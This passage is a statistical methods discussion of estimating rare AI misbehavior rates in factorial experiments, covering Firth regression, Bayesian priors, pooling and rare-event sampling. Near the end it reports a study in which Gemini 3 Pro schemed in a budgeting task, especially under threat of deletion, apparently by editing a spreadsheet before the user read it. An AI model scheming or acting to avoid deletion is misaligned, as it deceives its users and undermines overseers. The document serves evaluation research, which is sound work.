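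Firth gave the general solution in *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (1993). Maximum likelihood estimates have a bias roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. He changed the equations that define the estimates to remove this part of the bias. R-universe's *Bias reduction using Firth's penalized likelihood technique* describes the remaining bias as proportional to 1/n². In logistic regression, the change is equivalent to adding ½ log|XᵀWX|, the log of Jeffreys' prior, to the log-likelihood. Any positive multiple of log|XᵀWX| would keep the estimates finite, as Kosmidis and Firth prove, but only ½ also removes the leading part of the bias, so users don't have to tune the penalty.

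Most earlier corrections computed the maximum likelihood estimate and then subtracted an estimate of its bias, which is impossible if the first estimate is infinite. Firth's equations don't require the maximum likelihood estimate. In *A Solution to the Problem of Separation in Logistic Regression* (2002), Heinze and Schemper called Firth's procedure an ideal solution for separated data. Its estimates were finite in their extensive simulations, and they conjectured that this would always be so.

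Firth sketched an argument in 1993 that the estimates are finite, and Kosmidis and Firth turned it into a proof in 2020. Ogawa and Tomo (2023), in *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models*, found a gap in that proof. The proof showed that the penalty falls without limit along any one path on which coefficients grow, but not that it falls fast enough in all directions at once. Ogawa and Tomo supplied the missing bound, so the estimates are still guaranteed to be finite as long as no term in the regression is redundant.

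Kosmidis measured how much Firth's method reduces bias by listing every possible result of an experiment with five groups of eight trials and a true slope of 1.5. Maximum likelihood overestimated the slope by 0.20 on average, even after he left out the 1.7% of cases where an estimate was infinite. Firth's method overestimated it by only 0.01 with all cases included, and its mean squared error was 0.27, compared with 0.37 for maximum likelihood.

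But the theory behind the bias reduction is a large-sample approximation, and what counts near the floor is the number of events. The binomial distribution gives the average Firth estimate for a single cell of 100 rollouts:

| True rate | True log-odds | Average Firth estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −3.48 | −3.47 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.43 |
| 0.5% | −5.29 | −4.81 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −5.20 |

At a true rate of 3%, the bias is close to zero. At 0.1%, the estimated log-odds are on average 1.7 too high, because no sample of 100 can give an estimate below −5.30. If a cell with a 0.1% rate is the baseline, the method underestimates the effect of adding a threat by about the same amount.

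### Profile penalized intervals

An empty cell is strong evidence against a high rate but hardly any evidence against a very low one. Wald intervals are symmetrical and can't reflect this difference, so Heinze and Schemper recommend profile penalized likelihood intervals. The Medical University of Vienna's *Firth correction* explains that these intervals can reflect the asymmetry.

The calculation is the same as for a likelihood ratio interval, except that every fit maximizes the penalized log-likelihood. The likelihood ratio test has a penalized version too. For the invented data, the results are:

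| Effect | Estimate | Wald interval | Profile interval | Wald p | Penalized likelihood ratio p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, no goal instruction | 2.63 | −0.3 to 5.5 | 0.5 to 7.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Goal instruction, no threat | 1.98 | −1.0 to 5.0 | −0.4 to 6.9 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Interaction | −0.67 | −3.8 to 2.5 | −5.6 to 1.9 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Whether the threat's effect is significant depends on the choice of interval. The effect is also significant under Fisher's exact test and the ordinary likelihood ratio test, so only the Wald test gives a non-significant result (p = 0.08). Replacing maximum likelihood with Firth's method therefore solves only part of the problem if the researcher keeps the Wald tests.

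The same weakness appears when estimating the empty cell's own rate. Converted from log-odds to rates, the Wald interval runs from 0.03% to 7.5% and the profile interval from 0.004% to 3.3%. A true rate of 7.5% would leave a cell of 100 empty about once in 2,400 experiments, so the Wald interval includes rates that the data practically rule out. The profile interval's upper limit is close to the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6%.

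The lower ends of the intervals need more caution. The data alone put no lower limit on the interaction, so the limit of −5.6 comes from the penalty. A paper that reports this limit should not present it as evidence that the interaction is no stronger than −5.6.

Kosmidis and Firth point out a related limit on both kinds of interval. An experiment of fixed size has a finite number of possible results, so its estimates have a largest and a smallest possible value. If the true effect is far enough outside that range, no interval will contain it. For example, with 100 rollouts, no profile interval for a single cell's rate includes a true rate below 0.004%, or about one in 25,000.

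### Inflated rates and two corrections

The added data have an event rate of 50%, so they pull every fitted rate toward 50%. When misbehavior is rare, this raises the predicted rates. In the invented experiment, Firth's method predicts 30.7 events, about 6% more than the 29 observed.

Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, give an approximate formula for the average predicted rate:

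(k + c/2)/(N + c)

where k is the number of events, N is the number of observations and c is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. The excess is therefore largest when events are few and coefficients are many. With 30 events in 3,000 observations and 11 coefficients, the formula gives a rate 18% too high, which matches the average of 17.9% in one of their simulations at that size and event rate.

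Firth's method particularly inflates predicted rates in factorial experiments where misbehavior is rare. A model of three on/off factors with all their interactions has eight coefficients. If 8 of 800 rollouts show misbehavior, the method in effect adds about four more, and the average predicted rate is almost 1.5% instead of 1%.

Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction), keeps Firth's estimates of the effects and the interaction and re-estimates only the intercept by maximum likelihood. This makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number.

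The second, FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate), treats the added data as a separate group:

1. Fit Firth's model and calculate the leverages.
2. Combine the real rollouts with the fractional events and non-events that the method adds.
3. Include an extra term that is 1 for the added data and 0 for the real rollouts.
4. Fit this enlarged data set by ordinary maximum likelihood.

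The extra term accounts for most of the difference between the 50% event rate in the added data and the much lower rate in the real rollouts. Without this term, the last step would give the same estimates as Firth's method.

| Cell | Observed | Firth | FLIC | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0% | 0.50% | 0.46% | 0.41% |
| Threat only | 6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Goal instruction only | 3% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
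| Both | 20% | 20.3% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| Total events | 29 | 30.7 | 29 | 29 |

Both corrections give the right total but not the right rate in each cell. FLIC lowers the log-odds by the same amount in every cell, so most of the events it removes come from the cell with both factors, where the Firth estimate was already close to the observed rate.

In 45 simulated scenarios with ten predictors, Puhr and colleagues found that Firth's method overestimated the average event rate by up to 19.4%. The two corrections removed this bias and made individual predictions more accurate, reducing the root mean squared error by up to 16% with FLIC and up to 23% with FLAC compared with Firth's method. In a study of 440 heart surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications at the site where surgeons had accessed a blood vessel, Firth's method overestimated the complication rate by 15%.

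Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC because of its smaller prediction errors. However, their simulations provide little evidence about empty cells, because at most 4 of the 1,000 data sets in any scenario were separated, and the analysis left those out.

The R package *logistf* offers both corrections alongside Firth's method and profile intervals. The corrections matter most for reporting predicted misbehavior rates. For the interaction in the invented data, FLIC gives the same −0.67 as Firth's method, and FLAC gives −0.68.

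## Weakly informative Bayesian priors

The counts in the invented data don't set a lower limit on the interaction, so any analysis that reports a finite range has to get that limit from something else, as Firth's method gets it from the penalty. The best argument for a Bayesian prior is that the researcher chooses the limit openly, in terms that readers can dispute, such as how many times a threat could plausibly multiply the odds of misbehavior. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) similarly argue in *Regression and Other Stories* that when a likelihood peaks at minus infinity, that value makes no sense as an estimate, and a prior can bring the estimate back to a reasonable value.

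A weakly informative prior rules out implausibly large effects and otherwise has little influence. Suppose the interaction has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the log-odds in the three cells with events have flat priors. The posterior median of the interaction is then −1.6, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 1.3. The upper end is close to the 1.41 from the likelihood ratio test, so it comes mostly from the data, while the lower end comes from the prior.

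The experiment raised the probability that the interaction is negative from 50% to 84%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with a prior symmetric around zero, seeing no misbehavior in the condition with neither factor raises this probability whatever the other counts are.

### A default for any logistic regression

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, proposed a prior that researchers could use routinely, without tuning it to each data set:

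1. Shift each on/off factor so that its mean is 0 and its two values still differ by 1. In a balanced experiment, the values become −½ and ½.
2. Shift and rescale every other variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which matches a balanced on/off factor.
3. Form interactions by multiplying the shifted variables.
4. Give each coefficient an independent Cauchy prior with center 0 and scale 2.5, and give the intercept one with scale 10.

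The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails are much heavier. A scale of 2.5 puts half the probability between −2.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to odds ratios between 1/12 and 12. Gelman and colleagues reasoned that a single variable rarely changes the log-odds by more than 5, since that would move a rate from 1% to 50%. Their prior applies this limit loosely, with a 30% probability of an effect larger than 5 in either direction and a 16% probability of one larger than 10.

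The rescaling also restricts interactions more than main effects. A balanced factor is −½ or ½, but the product of two such factors is −¼ or ¼, and the product of three is −⅛ or ⅛. All the coefficients have the same prior, so a two-way interaction can shift the log-odds half as far as a main effect, and a three-way interaction a quarter as far. The coefficient of the two-way product is still the interaction as defined for the invented data. Under this prior, a difference of 2.5 between the threat's effects with and without the goal instruction is therefore as plausible as an average effect of 2.5.

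Gelman and colleagues tested the prior on 45 public data sets. They split each one into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part with a model fitted to the other four. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 had the smallest average error. The errors of ordinary logistic regression and Firth's method were too large to fit on the graph. Gelman and colleagues still recommend a scale of 2.5, because they think a default should contain less information than researchers have.

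This is good evidence that some restriction on coefficients improves predictions, but it is less informative about misbehavior experiments. The outcome's frequency in the 45 data sets ranged from 13% to 79%, so it was never close to zero. The test also measured prediction error, and a model can predict outcomes well while estimating an interaction badly.

One objection to these priors is that they always give an estimate, which can hide the fact that the data don't determine one. Gelman and colleagues reply that researchers can also fit the model by maximum likelihood, and that separation is information they would lose by dropping the predictor. In their survey data on the 1964 US presidential election, no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate. The prior made the coefficient for race finite in that year and barely changed the estimates for other elections.

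The prior can also matter when there is no separation. In an experiment on 20 animals given different doses of a toxin, the prior cut the estimated effect of the dose from 10.2 to 5.4. Gelman and colleagues prefer the lower estimate because it fits the data almost as well and they doubt that the effect is as large as 10.2.

### Priors entered as extra data

Gelman and colleagues arrived at the scale of 2.5 by imagining half an event and half a non-event. If β is the log-odds of the event, the likelihood of those two halves is

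e^(β/2)/(1 + e^β)

This curve, scaled so that its total probability is 1, is the log-F(1,1) distribution. Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia recommend it as a default prior in a paper that Gelman (2014) discusses. The general version, log-F(m,m), corresponds to m/2 events and m/2 non-events, so a larger m gives a stronger prior. Log-F(1,1) gives a 95% probability that an odds ratio is between 1/648 and 648. For log-F(2,2), the 95% range is 1/39 to 39.

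Because the prior has the same form as data, any program for logistic regression can use it. For each coefficient, the researcher adds a row with m/2 events and m/2 non-events. In that row, the coefficient's predictor is 1 and all others, including the constant for the intercept, are 0. Ordinary maximum likelihood on the enlarged data then finds the peak of the posterior.

Applied to all three effects in the invented data, with the factors coded as −½ and ½, log-F(1,1) gives these results:

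| | Firth | Log-F(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| Threat's odds ratio, no goal instruction | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| Threat's odds ratio, with goal instruction | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Rate with neither factor | 0.50% | 0.48% |
| Total predicted events (29 observed) | 30.7 | 29 |

Firth's method pulls rates toward 50%, while the log-F rows pull effects toward zero without penalizing the intercept, so they do not inflate the total.

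This difference matters most when cells vary greatly in size. Suppose 50 of 10,000 rollouts show misbehavior in one condition and none of 50 do in another. Firth's method estimates a rate of 0.5% in the large cell and 1% (0.5/51) in the empty one, which reverses the direction of the observed difference. With a log-F(1,1) prior on the effect, the estimate for the empty cell is about 0.3%. *Separation and rare events* describes the same reversal in large political data sets and reports that weakly informative priors centered at zero can prevent it.

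Greenland and Mansournia prefer to put no prior on the intercept, or one with a shifted center, because an intercept can reasonably be extreme. Gelman accepts the reasoning but hesitates to recommend using no prior, because the intercept then has no finite estimate if a data set contains only failures. In misbehavior research, this happens when a model never misbehaves, which can easily occur. GPT-5 never misbehaved in most of the environments that Järviniemi and colleagues used.

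### How heavy the tails should be

Under separation, the prior's tail matters far more than usual. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, Rainey (2016) argues that researchers should choose the prior deliberately. He found that Jeffreys' prior, which Firth's method uses, often gives smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly skeptical priors.

His main theorem concerns a coefficient for which the likelihood keeps rising toward a limit as the coefficient moves in one direction. If the prior is a proper distribution, with a total probability of 1, then far out in that direction

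posterior density ≈ k × prior density

where k is a positive constant. The proof, in his *Technical Appendix for “Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models”*, follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and divided by the likelihood's average over the prior. Once the likelihood is practically at its limit, it is just another constant, and only the prior still varies.

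In the invented data, consider the threat's effect without the goal instruction, where the counts are 0 and 6. With a flat prior on the log-odds in the threat cell, the likelihood of an effect of 6 is already 98% of its limit. The data therefore can't distinguish an effect of 6 from one of 60, but the choice of prior can:

| Prior on the threat's effect | Peak of posterior | Median | 95% interval | Probability of an effect above 10 |
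|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 to 113 | 28% |
| Log-F(1,1) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 to 9.5 | 2% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 to 6.4 | 0.02% |

An effect of 113 is an odds ratio of about 10^49. The Cauchy prior gave effects above 10 a probability of 8%, and the data raised it to 28%. Six events in 200 rollouts made small and negative effects improbable, so the probabilities of the remaining effects all grew by the same factor k, about 3.6, without the data favoring effects above 10 over moderate ones.

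The posterior peaks are almost identical, so software that reports only the peak and the curvature around it, as the program of Gelman and colleagues does, hides most of the difference between the posteriors. In a simulated example in Rainey's appendix, a normal approximation of this kind missed much larger values that were plausible under the full posterior.

Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, showed that the posterior mean may not exist under Cauchy priors. A Cauchy distribution has no mean, because its tails are so heavy that the average over them does not converge. By Rainey's theorem, the posterior can inherit such a tail. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has a posterior mean if and only if its predictor is not a solitary separator. A solitary separator separates the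 data at zero without the intercept or any other predictor, meaning that it is never negative for events and never positive for non-events, or the other way round.

Whether the invented data meet this condition depends on the coding. If the baseline is the cell with neither factor, the separating weights involve all four terms, so there is no solitary separator and every posterior mean exists. The same is true of the −½ and ½ coding. But if the baseline is the cell with both factors, the interaction term is 1 in the empty cell and 0 everywhere else, which makes it a solitary separator, so the interaction has no posterior mean. This coding was the most convenient for maximum likelihood because only the interaction was infinite.

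A posterior sampler will report an average even when the posterior mean doesn't exist. Ghosh and colleagues simulated 30 observations with a solitary separator and drew a million samples. The running average of the separator's coefficient never settled under the Cauchy prior but converged quickly under the normal prior. In a second data set without a solitary separator, the mean existed but the sampled coefficients were still unusually large. The posterior mean always exists under normal priors, and under Student-t priors with more than one degree of freedom, because those priors have means and the likelihood never exceeds 1. Ghosh and colleagues favor normal priors for separated data because these priors gave more reasonable coefficients and predicted about as well.

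The argument for the Cauchy prior is that some effects are enormous, and a normal prior would shrink them too much. Gelman and colleagues suspected that many true coefficients are small and a few are very large. But Gelman wrote in 2014 that their Cauchy prior is too weak in general, and that he had been moving toward stronger priors in his own work. Lighter tails seem clearly better for an experiment with an empty cell. A researcher who still uses a Cauchy prior should report the posterior median, which always exists.

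### Checking a prior before fitting

A scale of 2.5 on the log-odds means little to most readers. Rainey's partial prior distribution translates it into rates, using only the part of the prior that matters under separation:

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood and note the direction in which the separating coefficient is infinite.
2. Fix the other coefficients at their estimates.
3. Draw values of the separating coefficient from its prior, keeping only those in the direction from step 1.
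4. Convert each draw into a rate, a difference between rates or a risk ratio, and check whether the results are believable.

For the threat's effect without the goal instruction, the rate with the threat stays at 6%, and each draw gives a rate without it:

| Prior on the threat's effect | Median rate without the threat | One draw in ten is below |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 110 million |
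| Log-F(1,1) | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A researcher who uses the Cauchy prior should therefore be willing to say there is a 10% chance that the rate without the threat is below one in 110 million.

Rainey argues that looking at the data before choosing the prior is not circular in this procedure, because the first fit only shows which region of the prior is relevant. He opposes judging a prior by whether its posterior looks reasonable, because that would bias the results. He also advises checking whether the conclusions hold under a range of priors, since the prior's scale can change them considerably.

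The third step is safer for main effects than for interactions, because we can reasonably assume that removing a threat does not increase misbehavior. But the interaction's estimate is −∞ only because of which cell is empty, so a check of its prior should include both positive and negative draws.

### Choosing a prior for a misbehavior experiment

The intercept's prior needs the biggest change from the usual defaults. For a single cell of 100 rollouts, a Cauchy prior with center 0 and scale 10 on the log-odds of misbehavior gives a 35% chance that no rollout shows misbehavior and a 35% chance that all 100 do, though nobody who runs these experiments expects all 100 to.

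Boonstra, Barbaro and Sen (2018), in *Default Priors for the Intercept Parameter in Logistic Regressions*, explain why this affects more than the intercept. When data are separated, extreme intercepts combined with extreme coefficients fit them well, so a prior that allows one also allows the other. They therefore set the scale of the intercept's prior by the sample size. For 400 rollouts, their recommended settings put 99% of the prior probability on rates between about 0.12% and 99.88%. In their simulations, such priors generally made the other coefficients more accurate when the data were nearly separated, and did no harm otherwise. But the priors are still centered at 50%, and they acknowledge that an intercept has no natural center.

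If the factors in a misbehavior experiment are coded as 0 and 1, the intercept is the log-odds of misbehavior with neither factor present, and the researcher can center its prior at a low rate. A normal prior with mean −4.6 and standard deviation 1.5 has a median of 1% and a 95% range from 0.05% to 16%. Under this prior, about 40% of baseline cells with 100 rollouts would contain no misbehavior. A researcher who expects more such cells, as the results of Hopman and colleagues suggest, would need a lower center.

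The priors on effects also need to be translated into rates. A standard deviation of 1.5 allows an experimental factor to multiply the odds of misbehavior by up to about 19 (the upper end of the 95% range), which would raise a rate of 1% to 16%. A standard deviation of 2.5 allows it to multiply the odds by up to 134, which would raise 1% to 58%. Other researchers can use what they know about language models to judge, and dispute, whether a replacement threat could plausibly have an effect that large.

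To set the prior's scale, a researcher can collect the log-odds effects of similar factors from earlier studies with enough events to estimate them, and use their typical size as the standard deviation. These effects will often be too large if the researchers tuned their scenarios until misbehavior appeared. A smaller standard deviation for interactions than for main effects is also sensible if the earlier studies support it.

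Finally, the researcher can run a prior predictive check, which means simulating whole experiments from the prior to see whether the counts look realistic. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends this check for evaluations of AI systems. To the complaint that priors are subjective, it replies that others can criticize a prior that is stated explicitly, and that a uniform prior is often hard to defend because evaluators already know something about how a model will perform.

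### Sharing information across scenarios

Many experiments use several scenarios or models, and these can supply part of the prior. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with hierarchical models, in which each scenario has its own log-odds drawn from a shared normal distribution. The software estimates the mean and standard deviation of that distribution together with the individual log-odds. This produces partial pooling, which moves each scenario's estimate from its observed rate toward the shared mean, and moves it further when the scenario has less data.

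Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on capability benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the statistical model estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The prior was narrow and implied that the standard deviation of the shared distribution was probably below 0.2. The two estimates are still 1.8 apart on the log-odds scale because thousands of answers easily outweigh such a prior.

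An empty cell of 100 rollouts can't do that. Suppose the other scenarios have an average misbehavior rate of 5%, and one scenario produces no events in 100 rollouts. Its most probable rate depends on how much the scenarios vary:

| Standard deviation across scenarios (log-odds) | Most probable rate in the empty scenario |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is above the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6%, so pooling has outweighed the scenario's own data. A researcher who copies the priors from the benchmark example could get this result without noticing. The example's prior for the overall mean is also centered at 50%, so it needs the same change as the intercept's prior. With only a handful of scenarios, the data provide little information about the standard deviation, so its prior needs as much thought as the prior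 for an effect.

Pooling assumes that the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the researcher has no reason to expect a lower rate in one than in another. This assumption often fails in misbehavior experiments. A model may recognize one scenario as a test, or may lack a tool that the forbidden action requires. Its true rate there could be practically zero, and the pooled estimate for that scenario would then reflect a risk that exists only in the others. Pooling can also make a scenario with an unusually high rate but few rollouts look safer than it is.

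If the researcher knows about the difference in advance, the model can include it as a predictor, so that each scenario's estimate moves only toward the estimates for similar scenarios. If not, a shared distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as a Student-t, lets an unusual scenario's estimate stay further from the rest. Heavy tails are useful here because the scenarios with plenty of events show how much variation is realistic. The same approach works for effects and interactions. The model can estimate a threat's effect in a scenario with an empty cell partly from the threat's effects in other scenarios, provided there is no reason to think the threat works differently in that scenario.

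One of the framework's rules for comparing results is unsafe for empty cells. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent when the narrower posterior interval lies entirely inside the wider one. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval is 0% to 24% for a cell with 0 events in 10 rollouts, and roughly 2% to 10% for a cell with 5 events in 100. The two rates would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first interval is wide only because there were so few rollouts.

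## Changing the scale or changing the experiment

Firth's penalty and a weakly informative prior both give the interaction a finite range, but neither adds evidence about the cell with no misbehavior. Its 100 rollouts are compatible with a true rate of 3%, 0.1% or one in a million, which are far apart on the log-odds scale. A researcher can instead measure the interaction on a scale where the difference between 0.1% and one in a million hardly matters, or run an experiment that produces misbehavior in every cell.

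### The interaction in percentage points

On the scale of rates, the interaction in the invented data is 20 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 11 percentage points. The empty cell adds little uncertainty to this number. If the baseline rate is between 0% and its Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 3.6%, and the other three rates are as observed, the interaction is between 11 and 14.6 points. On the log-odds scale, the same range of baseline rates allows any interaction from −∞ to 1.6.

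The simplest interval uses the sum of the variances of the four rates, each p̂(1 − p̂)/n. The standard error is 5.0 points, and the 95% Wald interval runs from 1.3 to 20.7 points. But the formula gives the empty cell a variance of zero, as if we knew its true rate was exactly 0%. With one empty cell, this error is small, since a true rate of 1% would add only 4% to the total variance. If all four cells were empty, however, the interval would run from 0 to 0, which would seem to prove that there is no interaction.

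Escudeiro, Freitas and Afreixo, in *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions*, compare several corrections. One of their examples is an interaction of this kind, between fiber and fat in the diets of 120 rats. The adjusted Wald interval adds 2/k events and 2/k non-events to each of k cells, which for four cells is half of each, the same addition that Firth's method makes. Zou, Huang and Zhang (2009), in *A note on confidence interval estimation for a linear function*, build the interval from the Wilson intervals of the separate cells:

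1. Calculate the Wilson interval for each cell.
2. For the lower end, find the distance from each observed rate to whichever Wilson limit would make the interaction smaller.
3. Square these distances, add them, take the square root, and subtract it from the estimate.
4. For the upper end, use the opposite limits and add the result.

| 95% interval for the interaction, in points | Invented data | Four empty cells of 100 |
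|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.3 to 20.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Adjusted Wald | 0.9 to 20.8 | −2.7 to 2.7 |
| Wilson-based | 0.2 to 21.3 | −5.2 to 5.2 |

In the Wilson-based interval, the empty cell affects only the upper end, because its rate could be as high as 3.7% but can't be below zero. A Bayesian analysis with a Jeffreys prior in each cell gives an interval of about 1 to 21 percentage points.

All four intervals barely exclude zero. If the cell with both factors had 19 events instead of 20, the Wilson-based interval would include zero.

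### What each scale measures

The invented data therefore contain some evidence of a positive interaction in rates but no evidence of one in log-odds (exact p = 0.61). These results are compatible because the model fitted earlier without a log-odds interaction still implies an interaction in rates. Its fitted rates of 0.55%, 5.45%, 2.45% and 20.55% give an interaction of 13 percentage points, slightly more than the observed 11.

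This happens whenever two factors multiply a low rate. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) note in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on some scale. Finding an interaction without specifying the scale therefore shows only that both factors have an effect.

Their main example is lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The interaction in risk is about +3 percentage points, but the log-odds interaction is negative because the odds ratio for both exposures is 0.80 times the product of the separate odds ratios. Removing asbestos from 1,000 smokers' homes would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers' homes. However, asbestos has a larger relative effect on non-smokers, multiplying their risk by 6.1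 and smokers' risk by 4.7.

A company deploying a model faces a similar decision. In the invented data, removing the threat from 100 deployments with the goal instruction would prevent 17 cases of misbehavior, compared with 6 in 100 deployments without the instruction. The interaction in rates is the difference between these numbers. It shows where a safeguard would prevent the most misbehavior, and it doesn't depend on whether the baseline rate is 0.1% or one in a million.

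The log-odds scale is more useful for studying how the factors work. Suppose a model misbehaves only if it first considers the forbidden action and then decides to take it. The threat raises the chance of the first step from 5% to 25%, and the goal instruction raises the chance of the second from 20% to 80%. Neither factor affects the other's step. The misbehavior rate is then 1% with neither factor, 5% with the threat alone, 4% with the goal instruction alone and 20% with both. The interaction is 12 points on the scale of rates but only 0.14 on the log-odds scale, as expected when the factors act separately. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, likewise recommends differences in rates for public health and a multiplicative scale for mechanisms that work in successive stages.

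Changing the scale therefore can't answer a question about mechanism. If a researcher wants to know whether a goal instruction makes a model more sensitive to threats, meaning that it increases the odds ratio, an 11-point interaction in rates doesn't answer the question. Switching to rates only after the log-odds estimate is infinite also gives the researcher a second chance at a significant result. VanderWeele and Knol suggest assessing both scales, which a researcher can commit to before collecting data.

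If a factor raises misbehavior in one condition and lowers it in the other, the interaction has the same direction on every scale. In the invented data, the threat raises misbehavior in both conditions, so this rule does not apply.

### How many rollouts it takes to see an event

If the question requires log-odds, the most direct solution is to collect more data. For a 95% chance of at least one event, a cell needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) rollouts, or about 3/p, where p is the misbehavior rate per rollout. The log-odds are still very uncertain with one event, but with five their standard error falls to about 0.45.

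| True rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one event | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 91,500 |

These numbers assume independent rollouts, so an experiment that repeats a few scenarios needs more.

A cell may stay empty even after many more rollouts. Suppose the cell with neither factor has no misbehavior in 1,000 rollouts instead of 100. The one-sided upper limit on its rate falls from 3.0% to 0.3%, but the Wald interval for the interaction from Firth's method is still about 6.2 wide, having moved from [−3.8, 2.5] to [−6.1, 0.1].

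The extra rollouts still help because they lower the whole interval. With the exact method, the upper limit for the interaction also falls, from 2.48 to 0.17, and the one-sided p-value for a negative interaction falls from 0.53 to 0.035. With such a low baseline, independent effects on the log-odds would produce more than 20 events in the cell with both factors. More rollouts can therefore show that an interaction is negative even if the baseline cell never produces an event, but they can't show how negative it is.

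The other cells limit precision too. Even if we knew the baseline rate exactly, the interaction in the invented data would have a standard error of 0.76, because two of the other cells have only 6 and 3 events. Its 95% interval would extend by a factor of 4.5 in either direction.

A researcher who can estimate the rates from a pilot study can save rollouts by dividing them unequally among the cells. Suppose the true misbehavior rates are 0.1% with neither factor, 6% with the threat, 3% with the goal instruction and 20% with both. An experiment needs a standard error of about 0.39 to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold interaction. That takes about 27,600 rollouts if the cells are equal, but only about 12,700 if each cell's share is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the cell's misbehavior rate. The baseline cell then gets 72% of the rollouts.

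Researchers should fix the number of rollouts in advance. Running an empty cell only until it produces one event overestimates the rate. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate (one event divided by the number of rollouts) averages 4.7%, because cells that happen to produce an event early get very high estimates.

### Sampling rare misbehavior more efficiently

When misbehavior is very rare, estimating its rate by ordinary sampling takes too many runs. Importance sampling draws runs from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often. It weights each misbehaving run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. For example, if the proposal misbehaves in 20% of runs, and each of those runs is 200 times less probable under the original model, the estimated rate is 20%/200, or 0.1%. A thousand runs from the proposal would contain about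 200 misbehaving runs, compared with about one in a thousand runs from the original model.

The method can fail without any obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes under-coverage, where the proposal rarely produces some kinds of misbehavior that the original model produces. If these kinds make up half of the original model's misbehavior, most samples will contain none of them, and the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Occasionally a sample will include such a run, and its very large weight will make the estimate jump.

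*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model. The method samples only from the original model and periodically moves the sampling budget toward unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal representations. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives on safety-related tasks.

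These methods estimate the rate in the original condition, so they can supply the estimate that an empty baseline cell lacks. But importance sampling requires the probability of every token, which isn't available for many commercial models. In a long agent run, the weight is also a product of thousands of ratios, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

### Raising the baseline

A cheaper option is to change the scenario so that the model misbehaves often, and then study the other factors in that scenario. Hopman and colleagues did this with the budgeting task in which Gemini 3 Pro had schemed in 3 of 100 rollouts. They added text encouraging the model to be agentic and goal-directed, taken from the system prompt of Comet, an AI web browser, and the scheming rate rose to 59%.

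Starting from 3%, they could have learned almost nothing about the other factors. Even if lowering the stakes had eliminated scheming entirely, the comparison would have been 3 events against 0, which gives a p-value of 0.25 in Fisher's test. Starting from 59%, the effects were unmistakable:

| Condition, with the added text | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| All incentives high | 59% |
| No threat of deletion | 3% |
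| The agent's work does not decide the outcome | 7% |
| All incentives low | 1% |

Removing the threat of deletion divided the odds of scheming by about 47, with a 95% Wald interval from 14 to 157. In some combinations of conditions, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later unexpectedly increased scheming, an effect that would have been hidden if scheming rates had been near zero. The agent's reasoning suggested that the remark drew its attention to the chance to edit the file before the user read it.

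But even with the raised baseline, the interaction is hard to estimate. The effects were so large that the scheming rate is again near zero in three of the four conditions in the table. If we treat the conditions as a two-by-two experiment, ignoring that oversight also differs in the last row, the log-odds interaction is 1.8, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.3. The single scheming rollout in the last row accounts for about two thirds of the estimate's variance.

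A higher starting rate might have helped. Another prompt, written to provoke scheming, raised the rate in this task to 91%. If the odds ratios were the same with that prompt, removing the threat of deletion would leave a rate of 18%, and removing the agent's influence would leave 35%. When the goal is to measure an interaction, choosing a starting rate that keeps the lowest cell away from zero matters more than getting the highest cell near 50%.

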